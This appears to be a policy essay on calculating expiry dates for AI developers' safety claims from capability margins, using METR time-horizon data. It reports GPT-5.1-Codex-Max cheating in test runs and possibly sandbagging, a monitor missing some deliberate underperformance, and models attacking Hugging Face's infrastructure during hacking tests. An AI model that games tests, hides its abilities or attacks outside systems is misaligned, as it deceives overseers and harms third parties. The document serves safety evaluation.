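A developer can calculate a claim's expiry date from its margin, the ratio of the dangerous level of ability to the measured one. A six-month limit for every claim is too long when a model only just fails a dangerous task, and needlessly short when it is far from succeeding.

If the ability doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) in *t* months. The claim fails when this factor reaches the margin, *M*. Solving for the time gives

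T = D × log₂(M)

where log₂(*M*) is the number of doublings in the margin. A margin of 2 lasts one doubling time and a margin of 8 lasts three. Even a tenfold margin lasts only 3.3 doubling times.

The right value of *D* depends on what the claim covers. For a claim about all of a developer's models, *D* should reflect how fast new models improve. A claim about one named model can become false only if someone gets that model to do more, so *D* should reflect how fast scaffolding, fine-tuning and similar methods improve.

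### METR's claim as an example

METR's November 2025 claim about AI research included most of the numbers needed for the formula. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and set a ceiling of 20 hours, which it still considered too low for the catastrophes it was assessing. The formula therefore gives the date when METR's evidence stops supporting the claim, which may be well before any model becomes dangerous.

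The ceiling is 7.4 times the measured horizon, or 2.9 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as in the long-run trend, the claim lasts about 20 months. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimated a year later, the claim lasts about 10 months.

Neither figure accounts for uncertainty in the measurement, and METR's 95% interval went up to 5 hours 50 minutes. Starting from that upper bound leaves a margin of 3.4, which lasts 6.4 months at the faster rate. Subtracting METR's 60-day allowance for unreleased models leaves 4.4 months, so the claim would have expired in early April 2026.

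| Starting point | Margin | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon, 2 h 42 min | 7.4 | 20.2 months | 11.6 months | 10.4 months |
| Upper limit, 5 h 50 min | 3.4 | 12.4 months | 7.1 months | 6.4 months |
| Upper limit, less two months for unreleased models | 3.4 | 10.4 months | 5.1 months | 4.4 months |

Nobody had the 3.6-month estimate in November 2025, but METR already knew of a recent trend of doubling every four months. With that trend, the calculation gives an expiry of about five months, but METR chose six. The calculation is more cautious than METR's because it combines the highest plausible starting point with fast growth, whereas METR let the two vary together.

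The formula also gives the margin a claim needs to last for a chosen period. To last six months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, a claim needs a margin of 3.2. Allowing for two months of unreleased progress and a measurement error of a factor of two raises this to 9.3. With a 20-hour ceiling, the measured horizon could then be at most about two hours, which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already exceeded.

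### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes smooth progress, but time horizons jump when new models are released. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra, when a 3.6-month doubling time would have given eight. A jump of that size makes a claim expire about two months sooner.

A lasting change in pace, like the one METR found at Anthropic, matters more. If the pace doubled one month after publication, a claim calculated to stay true for 6.4 months would stay true for only 3.7.

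The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard. Fithian found that this assumption is badly wrong for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, but close to right for shorter and longer tasks. For a model with a three-minute horizon and a danger level of 30 minutes, the formula would give 12 months, which is far too long. METR's example starts well above that range, so this error should affect it much less.

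Poor proxy tasks can distort the margin itself. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's idea to a different set of machine learning tasks and estimated GPT-5's horizon at 14.5 hours, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. With a 20-hour ceiling, the claim would last 11 months on METR's tasks and about seven weeks on the WeirdML tasks. Neither answer is wrong in itself, but a ceiling chosen for one set of tasks has no meaning on another, so evaluators need to set the danger level on the same tasks they use to measure the model. The growth rates on the two sets are much closer, with horizons on the WeirdML tasks doubling every 4.8 months.

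The calculated date can also be too early. Naam found that extrapolated horizons were 33 times too long, or about five doublings, for OpenAI's internal research. If the danger depends on similarly messy work, a date based on the benchmark is about 18 months too early at the current doubling rate.

Nearly saturated tests can produce an expiry date earlier than the measurement. METR (2026) reported in February that even its enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated. The interval for Opus 4.6 went up to 66 hours, and dividing a 20-hour ceiling by that upper limit gives a margin of 0.3. The logarithm of 0.3 is negative, so the formula puts the expiry date about six months before the measurement. The evidence therefore cannot support the claim for any length of time, and the developer should not publish the claim.

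### Four designs for an expiry rule

The simplest design is a fixed calendar date, like the six-month schedules in some company frameworks and the EU's Code of Practice. It needs no measurement, and nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived. But it gives a weak model and a borderline one the same period.

Calculating the date from the margin corrects this and gives developers a reason to measure carefully. It also gives them a reason to set the danger level too high, because doubling that level extends the claim by one doubling time. Someone other than the developer should therefore set the level before the test.

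A third design ends the claim when a named event happens. Suitable events include:

- a new scaffold that raises the model's score by a stated amount
- a fall in the price of computation, which lets the same attacker buy more attempts
- a score above a set level on a named test
- an open-weight model as strong as the one the claim covers, which attackers could use without the developer's safeguards.

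OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something similar in November 2026, but with a limit on development instead of an expiry rule. Each lab would set limits based on pretraining loss (a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training) and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal but thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a model could become a much better hacker without crossing a limit on loss.

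An event is a useful trigger only if people can agree that it has happened. Cotra explains that Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase to be plausibly due to AI. Both conditions take judgement, which helps explain why Cotra and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company had crossed the threshold. A trigger should be something that outsiders can observe, such as a published score.

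The fourth design is continuous monitoring of the assumptions behind the claim. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors, preferably from outside the company, keep checking whether a safety case still holds and revoke the certification as soon as evidence invalidates it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from self-driving cars to automate part of this process. The developer links claims in the safety case to measurable indicators, so that when an indicator crosses its limit, people know which part of the argument to revise.

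METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max already lists things to monitor. OpenAI assured METR that the measured abilities fitted the growth in effective training compute, that nothing in training had pushed the model to hide its reasoning, and that the company was not relying on the model for critical safety work. Under continuous monitoring, OpenAI would have had to tell METR as soon as any of these assurances stopped being true.

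### Two past claims under the four designs

METR's claim about OpenAI's models apparently held until it expired, so all four designs would have ended it in time. The designs would have faced a harder test if METR had claimed that *no* leading model would exceed 20 hours. METR's evidence could no longer rule out a model exceeding 20 hours from 19 December 2025, when METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results with a 95% interval that went up to 20 hours 25 minutes.

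| Design | Date of lapse | Compared with 19 December |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed six months | 19 May 2026 | 151 days late |
| Calculated from the upper limit, with a four-month doubling time and two months for unreleased models | About 24 April 2026 | 126 days late |
| Named event (the upper limit for any leading model passes 20 hours) | 19 December 2025 | Same day |
| Continuous monitoring of whether the tests still work | By February 2026 | Up to about two months late |

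The calculated date is late because METR's measurements lost precision faster than the models improved. The measured horizon of Opus 4.5 was only about five hours, but the interval around it was wide enough to meet the trigger condition. Even a fixed three-month limit would have kept the claim in force until 19 February, two months too long.

OpenAI's statement of 9 July 2026 that its best model was below the Critical level for hacking stopped being true on 1 September. With a three-month limit, the statement would not have expired until 9 October. OpenAI had not published how far below that level the model was, so nobody could have calculated an expiry date.

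If OpenAI's July claim had included a named event as a trigger, such as AI models carrying out a whole attack on an outside organisation by themselves, OpenAI would have had to suspend the claim within 12 days of publication, six weeks before announcing that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. On 11 July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, the models attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, describe this as the first confirmed public case of such an attack. A suspension would not have meant that the claim was false, because whether it was false depended on how well defended Hugging Face was.

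Event rules worked best in both cases, but both events were public. An event rule would miss a claim that became false without a public event. Nobody has repeated RAND's 2024 planning exercise with newer models, so an event rule would have left its conclusion in place for almost three years. The best design is probably a calculated expiry date with a fixed maximum, plus a short list of events that can bring the date forward. Monitoring is worth its greater cost where a company already has outside evaluators on site.

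### What should happen at expiry

A new test can renew an expiring claim. METR's evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, so testing has to start well before the expiry date. For a claim about a developer's best models, the new test will usually show a smaller margin than the previous one, so each renewal will tend to be shorter than the last.

Developers will eventually be unable to renew a claim that their models cannot do dangerous tasks. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous abilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but expect them to work poorly for very capable systems, because a system that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of those abilities.

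The developer then needs a different kind of safety argument. It could make a control argument, which relies on its safeguards, or it could argue that the system is trustworthy, meaning that the system could cause harm but reliably behaves as intended. For still more advanced systems, Clymer and colleagues suggest deferring to AI advisers whose judgement people have good reason to trust. OpenAI combined two approaches in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, treating the model as High in biology and using the corresponding safeguards, but stating that it was below High for AI self-improvement.

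No company can write and test a new safety argument on the day the old one expires. Stronger safeguards should therefore start automatically when a claim expires and stay in place until a new test supports the claim again. A late test would then inconvenience the developer instead of extending the claim. Some biologists and security researchers will get refusals that turn out to have been unnecessary, but the developer can reverse this within days.

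Safeguards on the public version of a model don't address dangers inside the company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal testing. The Hugging Face attack is an example. For claims about autonomous attacks or AI research, the default action should also include tighter isolation and limits on what the model may do internally.

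### Models with published weights

None of these defaults works once people outside the developer have downloaded the weights. Publishing the weights is the last decision the developer controls, so the margin has to cover the whole period of use from the start.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. It asks developers to predict how a model will improve with better elicitation over the next three to six months, and over 12 to 24 months if the weights will be public.

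Anthropic informally estimates that improvements after pretraining are worth a threefold increase in effective compute per year, which gives a rough idea of the margin needed. Over two years the increase is ninefold, not counting any further training on dangerous material. Anthropic's 2023 buffer was sixfold and was meant to last only until the next test.

The additional harm from a two-year-old model's weights is often smaller than the formula suggests, because attackers will have moved on to better models. But McCaslin and colleagues warn that when developers judge models only against other models, each release can look harmless beside the previous one while the absolute level of danger keeps rising.

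An expiry date for a claim about an open-weight model is still useful to other people. Before the date arrives, suppliers of dangerous materials could tighten their controls and companies could fix vulnerable software. The developer could also commit not to publish a stronger successor after that date without a new safety argument.

### Drugs and nuclear reactors

Drug companies calculate expiry dates in a similar way, described in Q1E, a 2003 guideline from the international body through which drug regulators agree on common standards. A company stores batches of the drug, measures them repeatedly and fits a line to the results. The shelf life ends where the 95% confidence limit, rather than the line itself, crosses the acceptable level. Starting METR's calculation from 5 hours 50 minutes follows the same principle.

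The guideline also limits extrapolation. Even with good data, the shelf life may be at most twice the period the company has observed, and no more than 12 months beyond it. By November 2025, METR had been making forecasts for about eight months. A comparable rule would have allowed its six-month claim but not the 20 months implied by the slower trend.

Drug companies can also speed up ageing by storing samples at 40°C, usually for six months. AI evaluators can do something partly similar. Giving a model a far larger token budget than attackers can afford today reveals some of what cheaper computation will make possible, although evaluators can't test the model with scaffolds that nobody has invented yet.

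A claim with an expiry date still needs triggers. Drugs have expiry dates too, but a company in the United States that learns that a batch already on sale has failed its specification must generally tell the Food and Drug Administration within three working days.

Nuclear reviews are much less frequent. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2013 guide on periodic safety reviews recommends one about every ten years, in addition to special reviews after major events. At the current rate, the AI time horizon would double more than 30 times in ten years. The useful part of the guide is that reviewers judge an old reactor against current safety standards as well as those in force when it opened. For an AI model, this would mean repeating the tests with current scaffolds and budgets instead of reusing an old score in a new report.

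If a reactor operator applies to renew its licence at least five years before it expires, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets it keep running the reactor until the commission decides, even if the licence expires first. A similar rule could keep an AI developer's claim valid until evaluators finish their review, provided the developer gave them full access at least, say, six weeks before the claim's expiry date. If it gave them access later than that, the claim would expire on the original date.

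### Objections

An expiry date looks more exact than the numbers behind it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max cheated in 14 runs, which METR counted as failures. METR also kept seven tasks that it had identified as problematic. When it counted those runs as successes and dropped those tasks, the upper limit rose from 5 hours 50 minutes to 17.4 hours. With a 20-hour ceiling and a 3.6-month doubling time, the claim would then expire in about three weeks instead of 6.4 months. METR considered even the higher figures far from concerning, so that ceiling may be stricter than necessary.

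Errors in the level of the horizon affect an expiry date more than errors in the measured growth rate. By ErnestScribbler's figures, a systematic error in human working times could move the date by more than four months, while the uncertainty in the doubling time would move a ten-month date by only about one. The choice between the old trend and the new one affects the date more than either error. Developers should include a date, because leaving it out implies that the claim will never fail, and they should publish their inputs and round the date down. The date only has to be accurate enough to decide when to check the claim again.

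A more practical objection is that evaluators are already short of time. METR got access to an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the supposedly final version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks. They often share one connection with a usage cap, which is too little for a large evaluation.

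Good tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. Expiry dates would add to the testing workload but also spread it out, since a model with a wide margin would need testing less often than under a fixed schedule.

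Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said that evaluators have to stay on companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions in METR's 2025 report that relied on confidential information, although METR says the company's review did not change any. In its 2026 study of Anthropic, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether redactions had affected important findings. An expiry rule needs at least that much independence, so that an evaluator can announce that a claim has lapsed even when the reason is secret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If this happens, it would solve much of the problem at one developer.

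Developers could also respond to expiry dates by making vaguer claims. A statement that a model "does not meaningfully help" attackers has no margin and so no date. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this with a credible outsider before testing. Their standard has 28 criteria, each with full, half or no credit, so readers can see what a report leaves out. It measures only how well a developer reports its tests, so a poor test can still score well. If a claim states no margin, regulators and customers should assume a margin of 1, which means the claim has already expired. This would put some pressure on developers to state one.

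Models that recognise tests are the hardest problem. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily tell that it was doing a METR task and might have underperformed on purpose. METR found no sign of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. However, its automated monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier check, so it could miss some real ones. If a model hides its ability, the margin is wrong from the start and no expiry date will correct it. Fine-tuning helps reveal hidden ability, and so does comparing the model's score with what its training would predict. A score well below that prediction should be treated as a reason to doubt the claim, not as evidence of a wider margin.

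### A model claim

The numbers in this example are invented. An outside evaluator sets the danger level for hacking at a time horizon of 40 hours, then estimates that a model's time horizon is at most 5 hours, which is lower by a factor of 8. Allowing for better scaffolding to double the model's time horizon leaves a factor of 4, or two doublings. At the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take 7.2 months, which the developer rounds down to set an expiry date seven months away.

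> Until 1 August 2027, no model that the company releases or uses internally will be able to take control of a monitored corporate network without human help, and the company will not publish the weights of any of these models. On 1 January 2027, an outside evaluator tested the strongest of them and found a time horizon for such attacks of at most 5 hours, one eighth of the danger level. The evaluator tested it without safeguards, after fine-tuning, with the best available scaffolding and 50 million tokens per attempt. The claim lapses early if anyone publishes a horizon above 20 hours for one of these models, if the price of computation halves, if an open-weight model matches the strongest of them on the same test, or if one of them breaks into an outside system. When the claim lapses, the company will apply its stronger hacking safeguards to all of these models within 24 hours, inside and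 outside the company, and will keep them in place until an outside evaluator supports a new claim.
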